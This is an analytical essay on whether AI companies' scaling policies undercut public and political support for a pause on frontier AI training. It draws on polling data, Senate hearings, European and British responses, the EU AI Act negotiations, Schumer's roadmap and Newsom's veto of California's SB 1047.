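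Half of the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey believed that developers would build AI with the abilities of a human expert under minimal safeguards. This suggests that if scaling policies were supposed to convince the public that developers had the danger under control, many people had either not heard that message or not believed it. General concern about AI had also grown. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021.

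### Would public support have been enough?

A government can ignore a majority that cares more about other things. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2023 fewer than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). When Fox News asked registered voters that spring how concerned they were about 16 issues, AI ranked 13th, with 56% concerned. In the Rethink Priorities poll that found twice as much support as opposition for a pause, 72% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities cautioned that there might be "little mass appeal" for positions more extreme than the public's current level of concern. AIPI, which had an interest in presenting AI as a pressing electoral issue, acknowledged in its launch announcement that AI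 was less salient than other topics.

People worried more about other effects of AI than about extinction, the main reason for a pause. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. AI Impacts concluded from the 2023 polls that people were mainly thinking of misinformation, automation and surveillance. In spring 2026, YouGov still found more people very concerned about misleading deepfakes (63%) than about extinction (18%). A legislator could have responded to these concerns by proposing labels on synthetic video or help for displaced workers, whereas a moratorium on training would not have removed the deepfake tools already in circulation.

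Political scientists disagree about how much the public influences policy, but they broadly agree that it has more influence on salient issues. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, a review of the research, Burstein (2003) concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a greater one on issues people consider important. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. States where a policy was more popular were more likely to have it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. Matches were more common on prominent issues.

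Gilens and Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a study of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on federal policy once the wishes of affluent citizens and organised interest groups were accounted for. Even changes that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. Critics have objected that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes prevailed. But the 43% figure does not depend on separating the two groups, and it shows how strongly the American system favours the status quo.

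A pause had less support than those proposals and faced most of the obstacles that this research identifies. It would have changed the status quo, few voters ranked the issue highly, and some of the richest companies in the country stood to lose from it. Adoption was still possible, because governments sometimes act on obscure issues when officials themselves are convinced. In such cases the officials' own views matter, and the polls mostly serve as reassurance that voters will not punish them.

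In July 2023, licensing and safety tests for AI were more popular than a pause and would have disrupted the industry less. A year later, TIME reported that the United States still had no comprehensive AI regulation and that federal legislation looked unlikely any time soon. If majorities of about 65% could not get these laws through Congress, a majority of 50 to 60% would probably not have produced a moratorium. Someone who accepts the wide version of the counterfactual might answer that voluntary commitments also weakened the case for licensing. On that view, the companies' promises caused nearly all federal AI legislation to fail, but low salience and a slow legislature could account for much of that failure.

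### Can leaders make voters care?

Pause advocates have a good reply to the argument from salience. Voters usually learn that a technical subject is urgent from experts, journalists and politicians, so low salience in 2023 may reflect how few prominent people were demanding a halt. On this view, scaling policies made people who might have led public opinion less likely to call for a pause, an effect that polls of voters probably wouldn't show.

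In an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, 300 volunteers each read or watched one of several media items about AI risk, and the average share who wanted a government moratorium rose from 22% to 35%. Support was highest, at 52%, among those who saw a CNBC item in which Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause. Volunteers also became more likely to say that they would vote in a referendum on the question. Support did not rise among those who saw the Fox News items, one of which covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. Only about 50 people took part in each survey, and they answered straight after seeing the material, so the results don't show whether they still cared a week later. The experiment also didn't measure whether AI had overtaken the economy or health care among their priorities.

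Events in 2023 provided a rougher test on a national scale. At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was about as clear a warning as developers could give, and no scaling policy yet existed to soften it. In early June, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, but figures collected by AI Impacts show little sign that people had become more alarmed. The share who worried "a fair amount" in daily life rose from 21% in April to 24%, the share who worried more than that stayed at 8%, and support for a six-month pause was 56%, about the same as in April.

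This test is limited because pollsters began surveying within days of the statement, which did not ask for a pause. A sustained campaign with a specific demand might have achieved more. But the result makes it less likely that a few more signatures from safety researchers, of the kind Leahy and Alfour wanted, would have made a low-priority issue a high priority.

AIPI instead thought salience was low because AI had not yet had more than moderate effects on people's lives. The later polls fit this explanation better than one based on leadership alone. Americans were using AI more, and seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that their views of it had soured. People can form such opinions from what happens at work, without an expert's warning.

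Leadership and experience can reinforce each other, and politicians get more attention than researchers. If a president or party leader had been willing to call for a halt in 2023, they might have moved voters in a way the May statement did not.

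## What officials said before any scaling policy existed, March to September 2023

Politicians began responding to the pause letter when it made the news in late March 2023, 174 days before Anthropic's scaling policy took effect. No official in that period could have rejected a pause because a scaling policy seemed good enough, so any refusal needs another explanation.

### The first replies from Washington

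Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, objected to a pause on 29 March, the day the letter made headlines. He told Fox News that a pause would leave the United States six months to a year behind unless the Chinese Communist Party could show it was stopping too. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on America's rivals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the drawbacks and thought a halt would leave AI development to "unscrupulous actors" and adversaries.

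Two senators were more sympathetic. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, said that when leading figures in technology were warning of danger, "we should be cautious". JD Vance, an Ohio Republican, said that if people like Musk were urging caution, he was "inclined to agree with them". But neither endorsed a moratorium or was ready for Congress to act. When Fox News asked about regulation, Bennet suggested a new agency in the long run but thought it was important in the near term "for tech to police itself". Vance said it was "way too early to say what role Congress should take".

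Bennet's answer is a problem for both sides of the argument. He was one of the senators most receptive to the letter, yet he did not want an immediate law. He was also willing to rely on companies' self-restraint nearly six months before any of them had published a scaling policy.

The White House had no comment at first. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which had not replied more than 24 hours later. At her briefing on 30 March she said that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from 2022, already addressed several of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. According to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, lawmakers generally did not acknowledge the letter. Silence is weak evidence of opposition, because officials ignore most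 open letters, but a government seriously tempted by a moratorium would probably have said more.

### The Armed Services hearing of 19 April

Three weeks later, Rounds put the idea of a pause to three witnesses at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity. He had already made up his mind. "The greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead", he said, as quoted in TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*

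All three witnesses agreed with him. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity firm Shift5, called a pause impractical and expected adversaries to keep working during one. Both men wanted the military to use more AI and led defence technology companies, so their opposition is unsurprising.

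Jason Matheny's testimony carries more weight because he headed RAND, a policy research organisation, and was worried about AI. He told the senators that large models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons, and he wanted the government to license new models and make companies report large training runs. But he thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause, and he was unsure how the United States would use the time.

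Matheny later qualified his answer. According to Defense Daily, he said the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their security so that adversaries could not steal their models. This gave senators a reason, in April, for a purely national pause that would not depend on China's agreement. Anthropic's policy later made security against theft a condition for training more dangerous models.

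Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, nevertheless asked the witnesses for recommendations that Congress could turn into legislation. Fox News reported that senators and witnesses preferred regulation to a halt in research, and that Washington had largely ignored the pause proposal for many of the reasons the witnesses gave.

### The Judiciary hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of its subcommittee's first hearing on AI, records a much fuller discussion of a moratorium. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, asked each of the three witnesses whether the letter's signatories were right.

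Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had signed it but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He now wanted a moratorium on deployment, under which companies would not release a system to something like 100 million people without outside review. He was not sure that anyone needed to stop training a successor to GPT-4. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, doubted that a pause was practical. When Hawley suggested that a pause might help people develop safety standards, she said companies should prioritize those standards anyway.

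Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin in the next six months. He objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen when it ended. He thought the important measures were outside audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. He expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would "need to take a pause", but he did not think they had reached that point.

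This is very close to the reasoning behind scaling policies, and Altman gave it to senators four months before Anthropic published one. Even without a written policy, then, anyone could have answered pause campaigners by proposing to stop only when tests reveal a danger, though a written policy may have made that answer more convincing. Altman also wanted the tests to have legal force, and he asked for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away.

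Two Democrats then rejected a pause in stronger terms than the witnesses had used. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards but said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "There will be no pause," and pointed out that no enforcement body existed. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

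Hawley came closest to arguing for a pause but did not say he supported one. After Montgomery questioned whether a pause was practical, he asked instead why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies for harm.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Montgomery proposed transparency and limits on the riskiest uses. Marcus suggested safety reviews like those for new drugs, an agency to monitor products after release, and research funding. Altman proposed licensing, tests for dangerous capabilities and independent audits. Kennedy's question let them ignore political obstacles, but none of them asked for a halt, even though Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

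Advocates of a pause could fairly object that the subcommittee had invited two company executives and a scientist who expected AGI to take perhaps 50 years. A researcher who feared catastrophe within a decade might have asked for much more. Both hearings support part of Leahy and Alfour's complaint, since people close to the industry told senators that a pause was impractical. But no witness could yet cite a scaling policy.

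### Replies from Europe

Italy took the most forceful government action of the period. At the end of March, days after the letter became news, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. The authority objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

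Italy's order showed how quickly a government could stop an AI product when an existing law gave it the power. But it was a privacy order covering one service in one country. It did not limit the capabilities of the next model, so it was not the kind of pause the March letter called for.

On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published their own letter. They wrote that AI was advancing faster and more unpredictably than they had expected, The Next Web reported. They promised to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). One of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist", though he saw it as a useful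 signal that the subject needed attention. These legislators took the signatories' concern seriously, but they did not put a pause in the law they were already writing.

British ministers were less receptive. When an MP asked whether the government would respond to the letter, Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, replied on 17 April that people had questioned whether some signatures were genuine and that some researchers cited in the letter had raised concerns. He also praised DeepMind as "at the forefront of responsible innovation". Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records, includes his answer on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

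On the same day, the Foreign Office answered a peer who had asked about working through the UN Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. According to the reply on Parallel Parliament, the government would need to adapt its regulation as AI became more powerful, but the letter was not aimed specifically at Britain or any other government. This was a weak excuse, since the letter had called on governments in general, and it let the Foreign Office avoid saying whether a pause was a good idea.

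### From a pause to licensing

By summer, American politicians were talking about AI legislation much more often. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, announced on 21 June that he was working on an "exceedingly ambitious" bill. His goals included protecting elections, workers and intellectual property while promoting American innovation (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*). He mentioned the risk that people would be unable to manage the technology at all, but did not propose stopping its development. Rounds, who had rejected a pause within hours, was one of the three senators helping him.

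Schumer, the most powerful senator on the subject, argued against relying on companies' good intentions or voluntary promises and concluded that Congress should regulate. He warned that companies might not add safeguards of their own accord, "certainly if their competitors are not required to insert them as well". Anthropic would cite the same collective action problem in 2026 when it weakened its policy.

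In July, before any developer had a scaling policy, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. These applied mainly to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The March letter had called for a pause in training above almost the same threshold. The companies agreed to test such models for biological, chemical and cyber risks before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, but the commitments did not limit how many they could train. The pledges were supposed to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so the administration presented them as a bridge to law.

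On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation. It would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body, which would run a licensing system and could audit them. The senators also wanted to make companies liable for harm. Both ideas had come up at their May hearing, where Altman and Lindsey Graham argued for licensing and Hawley proposed lawsuits.

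A licensing body could in principle delay a training run by refusing a licence, so this framework was much closer to a pause than the White House commitments were. But it set no capability level at which training had to stop. Blumenthal had rejected a halt in May and now wanted developers to qualify for a licence. The proposal came 11 days before the first scaling policy, so the two senators had already settled on a measure milder than a pause.

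These are the views of a few prominent people. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group, elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They questioned 524 in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023, after the letter.

The share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022 officials were about evenly split on whether AI's overall impact by 2100 would be good or bad, but by 2023 pessimists outnumbered optimists 55% to 22%.

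Across both years combined, 80% of the officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use were safe, robust and fair. The main findings do not cover a halt to training, so they do not show how many local officials would have supported one. They do show that support for regulation was growing quickly just before scaling policies appeared, especially in the party usually more hostile to it.

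Local officials would also not have been the ones to decide on a pause. Most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt they knew too little to make them. Hatz and colleagues did not repeat their questions after September 2023, so their survey cannot show whether scaling policies later reduced this appetite.

### The reasons, counted

None of the ten officials and governments whose responses are described above endorsed a pause. Four members of Congress (Rounds, Obernolte, Blumenthal and Booker) rejected the idea outright, and Tudorache called it alarmist. Three other members (Bennet, Vance and Hawley) showed some sympathy or interest. The White House and the British government avoided a direct answer.

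| Reason for not pursuing a pause | Who gave it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rival countries would carry on | Rounds, Obernolte, Blumenthal | 3 |
| Officials were already working on rules | White House, British government, Tudorache | 3 |
| Nobody could enforce a pause | Rounds, Booker | 2 |
| The letter was alarmist or unreliable | Tudorache, British government | 2 |
| Companies could be trusted to act responsibly for now | Bennet, British government | 2 |
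| AI's benefits outweighed its costs | Obernolte | 1 |
| It was too early to know what Congress should do | Vance | 1 |

Some officials appear more than once, and Hawley gave no reason of his own. The row on companies includes remarks that only weakly support the preemption charge. Bennet was talking about regulation in general, and Scully praised DeepMind only in passing.

The count excludes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, because his remarks appear to date from September, possibly after the first scaling policy. Cruz said that Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good, and that the United States had to keep its lead. "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development, let's pause before we regulate," he said.

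Ten people is a small sample, and journalists chose many of them. Politicians also don't always give their real reasons in public, and one who dislikes regulation may find it easier to talk about China. Even so, the outright opponents mostly gave reasons that a scaling policy could neither create nor remove. A promise by Anthropic would not make China stop or create the enforcement body that Booker said was missing. These officials would probably have opposed a pause in 2024 whether or not developers had published scaling policies.

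The charge is more plausible for politicians like Bennet, who was worried, had no firm position on a pause, and was prepared to let companies police themselves for a while. If scaling policies changed any minds in Congress, they probably changed those of politicians like him. But the policies could have lost campaigners his vote only if he would otherwise have moved from general caution to support for a halt, which would have been a large shift.

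### How good a test is it?

The fact that no government adopted a pause between March and September 2023 proves almost nothing, because Congress would have been unlikely to pass any major AI law in six months. Endorsing a proposal takes much less time, and introducing a bill is also fairly quick. Rounds had an opinion within a day. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the May hearing that she and colleagues had just introduced a bill on AI in political advertisements. Blumenthal and Hawley went from that hearing to a licensing framework in less than four months. A senator who wanted a moratorium had time to say so and to draft one, but none of the senators most active on AI did. The short period therefore weakens the test for the upper steps of traction, but much less for endorsements and bills.

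A more serious problem is that concern was still rising. All the outright refusals came before 30 May, when the heads of the leading developers signed the statement on extinction risk. Officials who dismissed a pause in April might have thought differently after that warning, and again after a year of more capable models. Their actions that summer suggest that growing concern was leading them towards regulation. Schumer promised guardrails three weeks after the statement. Hawley, who had asked whether a pause would help, endorsed licensing. But this evidence covers only three and a half months. Support for regulation among local officials had risen by 18 points in a year, and nobody can say where that trend would have ended if no developer had offered a scaling policy. The test shows that officials did not need scaling policies to reject a pause in spring 2023, but it is much weaker evidence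 about what they would have wanted by the end of 2024.

From 21 July, officials could point to the commitments companies had made to the White House, which shortens the period without formal commitments from 174 days to 114. This doesn't affect the narrow version of the counterfactual, which keeps those commitments, or the outright refusals, which all came before that date.

These statements are a much weaker test of the wide version, which removes all voluntary commitments, because officials were counting on some voluntary restraint from the beginning. Bennet did so in March, and at the start of the May hearing Blumenthal said that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress" and invited voluntary action. Altman could already tell senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. In 2023 politicians never faced an industry that refused to promise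 anything, so we cannot tell from their statements how they would have treated one.

These statements show that demands for law could grow alongside voluntary promises. Blumenthal asked for voluntary action in May and proposed compulsory licensing in September, seven weeks after the companies made their pledges to the White House. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing around the same time, Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, argued that the government should make key parts of a federal risk management framework compulsory, according to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. Some companies had already adopted the framework voluntarily.

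## What lawmakers did after the policies appeared, late 2023 and 2024

From 19 September 2023, an official who wanted to refuse stronger rules could cite a scaling policy as a reason. If the policies satisfied lawmakers, some of them should have done so. Leading officials set out their positions over the next year in a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, two speeches by Chuck Schumer, a Senate roadmap and Gavin Newsom's veto of a California bill. Only the joint paper proposed building on company practice instead of detailed legal rules, and it did not mention scaling policies. The officials with the most influence over the outcome therefore did not make the argument in any of these five documents, though others may well have made it in hearings and debates, where lawmakers said far more.

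### France, Germany and Italy oppose rules for foundation models

In the autumn of 2023, negotiators from the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, were settling the final text of the EU's AI Act. Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, and the negotiators had made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy then opposed the scheme under pressure from AI companies in their own countries.

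On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a counterproposal, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), as a "non-paper", an informal document that governments use in negotiations. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The compulsory part was for developers to make available a model card for every foundation model, describing how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers' existing practices would determine most of the card's contents. The examples given were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

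A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no penalties at first. Governments could introduce them only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period without correcting the problem, and only after a further study of what had gone wrong.

The three governments gave mostly economic reasons. They wanted European companies to be able to compete in what they called the global race of AI, and they thought unnecessary paperwork would hold those companies back. They also objected to "un-tested norms" for foundation models. Their main argument of principle was that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, combined the two points when he said Europe had to regulate applications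 "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Reuters, published in Inquirer as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

This is the best example of officials preferring company practice to law, and it came two months after the first scaling policy. It supports the broad version of the charge, in which developers make no voluntary commitments at all. Without an established practice to point to, the three governments would have found it harder to present self-regulation as a serious alternative.

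The paper by France, Germany and Italy gives little support to the narrow version. None of the practices it lists involves a capability threshold or a promise to stop training. For principles, it refers to the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced guidance for AI developers, and to an article on codes of conduct in the draft Act. Anthropic had published its scaling policy by then, but OpenAI's followed a month later and Google DeepMind's six months later. The three countries could have written the same paper even if no scaling policy had existed.

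The paper was also an attempt to avoid graduated rules for powerful models, which were much milder than a pause. A government that objects to regulating the technology itself, rather than its applications, can't easily support a halt to training. Scaling policies are based on the opposite idea, that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous whatever its intended use. An official who took them seriously would have had less reason to accept the three governments' argument.

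Parliament resisted. Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, had said on 15 November that negotiators might have to leave the model rules out of the text and settle them later, but that this was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association, reported that Carme Artigas, the Spanish official whose government chaired the Council, was open to changing the rules as long as the transparency requirements were kept. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the graduated approach but weakened the regulation overall.

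The final EU AI Act put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and controls on systemic risk. The European AI Office and national authorities can enforce these duties with penalties, according to an update to *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* by the auditing company BABL AI. The three governments therefore failed to replace law with self-regulation, though they may have weakened the law.

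This outcome counts against the charge that company policies preempted a pause. If company promises had satisfied European lawmakers, they should have dropped the model rules first. Instead, they rejected the promises as a substitute for law and still did not halt training. Something other than satisfaction with voluntary measures must explain most of their lack of interest in a pause.

### The executive order and the Senate forums

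On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required AI developers to report the results of their safety evaluations to the government. Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, complained that the wording did not make clear whether developers had to run any evaluations, and pointed out that a duty to report without a duty to test would give them a reason not to test. The order came three months after the White House announced its first voluntary commitments, so the administration did not regard those commitments as sufficient. But the administration was asking for information, and even a strict reading of the reporting duty would have let developers continue training.

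Congress was meanwhile working through Schumer's group of four senators, which also included Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* described their priorities just before they opened a series of private "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September, six days before the first scaling policy, Anthropic's, took effect. Young said that one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI might help someone make a lethal biological weapon. He wanted to identify existing laws that covered AI and adapt them where necessary. Rounds said the group's goal was "to make sure that AI development occurs in the United States" and to make it harder for rivals. The senators also wanted more money for research. The group was planning guardrails and investment, and showed no sign of seeking a halt.

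The forums gave supporters of a pause some access to lawmakers. More than 150 experts took part in the nine sessions. Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter, attended the first. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, attended one in October, but that session was about supporting American innovation and was not an ideal setting to argue for a pause.

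The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) reminded participants of the letter and its request for a six-month pause. He asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed, and whether other countries would follow if the United States put up guardrails to prevent or slow AGI development. Senators had raised much the same doubts in the spring.

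Two of the written statements gave senators a direct choice between a scaling policy and a halt. Jared Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the conditional pause in Anthropic's policy would encourage the company to solve its safety problems, because solving them would let it resume scaling. He hoped other laboratories would adopt similar policies and compete on safety. He described such policies as a "prototype and test case" for regulation and did not suggest that they made regulation unnecessary.

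Bourgon, by contrast, asked for a halt. He was chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and he thought human extinction was the most likely result of building such AI before solving that problem. He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the coalition. At home, he proposed a registry of advanced chips and a new office to license frontier models. In the meantime, he suggested, the government's AI Safety Institute could have the power to stop a project if evaluations revealed a national security emergency.

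He also told the senators that he thought scaling policies were not enough, and named Anthropic's. He argued that the soaring value of AI companies gave them an almost insurmountable incentive to keep going, even when their systems posed severe risks. He said voluntary processes were too new to prevent a catastrophe in the short term, so the government should step in. Anyone who had read both statements knew that a scaling policy existed, what it promised and why a critic distrusted it.

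Schumer does not seem to have taken the policy as a reason to relax. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points he thought everyone could agree on, including that government must "create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies. He had taken the same view in June. The statement mentioned neither a pause nor company promises.

Young's remarks after the forum fit the preemption charge better. He told reporters that it would be too simple to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else, because there were many gradations in between, and that lawmakers needed a way to measure them. This is close to the logic of Anthropic's safety levels, and he had just spent the morning with Kaplan and Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. But Young did not credit either company with the idea. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’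 artificial intelligence*, which reported his comments, also described a clear divide among the panellists over how serious the danger was, so he could have reached the same view by listening to them disagree.

### The roadmap of May 2024

After the forums, Schumer planned for Senate committees to start writing AI legislation in early 2024, but the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 15 May, was a 31-page list of recommendations. The most specific was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

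The four senators encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on a system's capabilities, and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. They also wanted committees to define AGI with expert help, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy on it. They did not recommend a pause, or the licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed the previous September.

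The senators also listed bills that they supported or thought committees should draw on. These would have given researchers shared computing facilities, funded prizes for technical breakthroughs, collected statistics on automation and jobs, helped small firms borrow money for software, and reviewed gaps in financial regulation. None would have limited training. The senators could have left out a pause bill, but they would probably have mentioned one with serious support. Schumer's reference to the March letter puts the pause on the first of the five steps of traction, discussion by officials.

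Many readers were disappointed that the roadmap proposed so little regulation of any kind. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* reported that it was "light on calls for specific regulations". A writer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal thought it was reasonable to expect an ambitious legislative proposal after so many warnings, and complained that the senators had asked for research money instead of proposing a law to slow AI down.

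Scaling policies may have helped to produce such a mild document. Its advice to companies relies on self-restraint, and "industry standards" would mean more once developers had published some. Its request for rules based on capabilities also resembles how scaling policies work, whereas the senators noted that others had proposed using computing power or the type of application. Scaling policies may have made the capability-based approach more familiar to the Senate.

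The senators, however, had emphasized investment and keeping AI development in the United States before the policies appeared. Bloomberg Government had also warned, before the first forum, that any AI bill would have to pass a deeply divided Congress with a crowded agenda, a poor record of regulating technology and an election coming. These obstacles are enough to explain why Schumer's promise of legislation turned into suggestions for committees. Senate committees did begin voting on AI bills that summer, and Schumer welcomed their progress two months after the roadmap appeared.

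Outside Congress, some people did argue openly for self-regulation. In autumn 2023, Mark Penn, chairman of the polling company behind the Harris Poll, published an opinion article in The Hill titled *Self-regulation is the answer to our AI quandaries*. He cited a survey in which 62% of voters wanted the technology industry, rather than lawmakers, to lead AI regulation, and he gave the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as a reason for optimism. His argument is almost exactly the one attributed to officials in the preemption charge, but Penn was a pollster, and he based it on the White House pledges, which would still have been made in the narrow version of the counterfactual.

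### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, came closer than any other bill to turning scaling policies into law. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, as well as modified versions on which someone else had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols and submit to outside audits, The Decoder reported.

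Under the bill, the state attorney general would have received developers' safety plans and could have held developers liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed some duties on companies that supply computing power for training.

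| | March 2023 letter | Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applied to | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Models that showed dangerous capabilities in tests | Models above a set cost and amount of computing power |
| Main demand | Stop for at least six months | Have matching safeguards ready, or pause until they are | Write and publish a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down, accept audits |
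| Who would enforce it | Governments, if laboratories did not stop by themselves | The company | The state of California |

A developer with a good scaling policy had already done part of what Wiener wanted. The important things SB 1047 added were legal liability and outside supervision. Developers could still train models above the bill's threshold if they met their obligations, so the bill does not count as a pause on the scale of traction.

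California's legislature "overwhelmingly passed" the bill, which people saw as a possible blueprint for national legislation (Michigan Public, 2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published scaling policies by then, so the vote suggests that a large majority of the state's legislators did not think such promises made legislation unnecessary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He was also worried about innovation in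 California, which was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill both too narrow in the systems it covered and too sweeping. Both objections also apply to a pause on training the most powerful models, which would not cover small models and would stop work on harmless uses of large ones along with dangerous ones.

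Newsom preferred to judge systems by where people use them, a position similar to that of France, Germany and Italy. The newsletter writer Zvi objected that this approach lets companies develop systems unsafely and then relies on unenforceable restrictions on what people do with them. Supporters of a pause and supporters of scaling policies could both agree with him, since both want measures that apply to the models themselves.

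Newsom did not cite company promises among his reasons for refusing SB 1047, though the leading developers already had safety protocols and mentioning them would have helped his case. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that there had to be clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. To show that work was already under way, he cited other government activity: guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, risk analyses by his own agencies, and more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. Other regulation is therefore more likely than company promises to have made it easier for him to refuse the bill.

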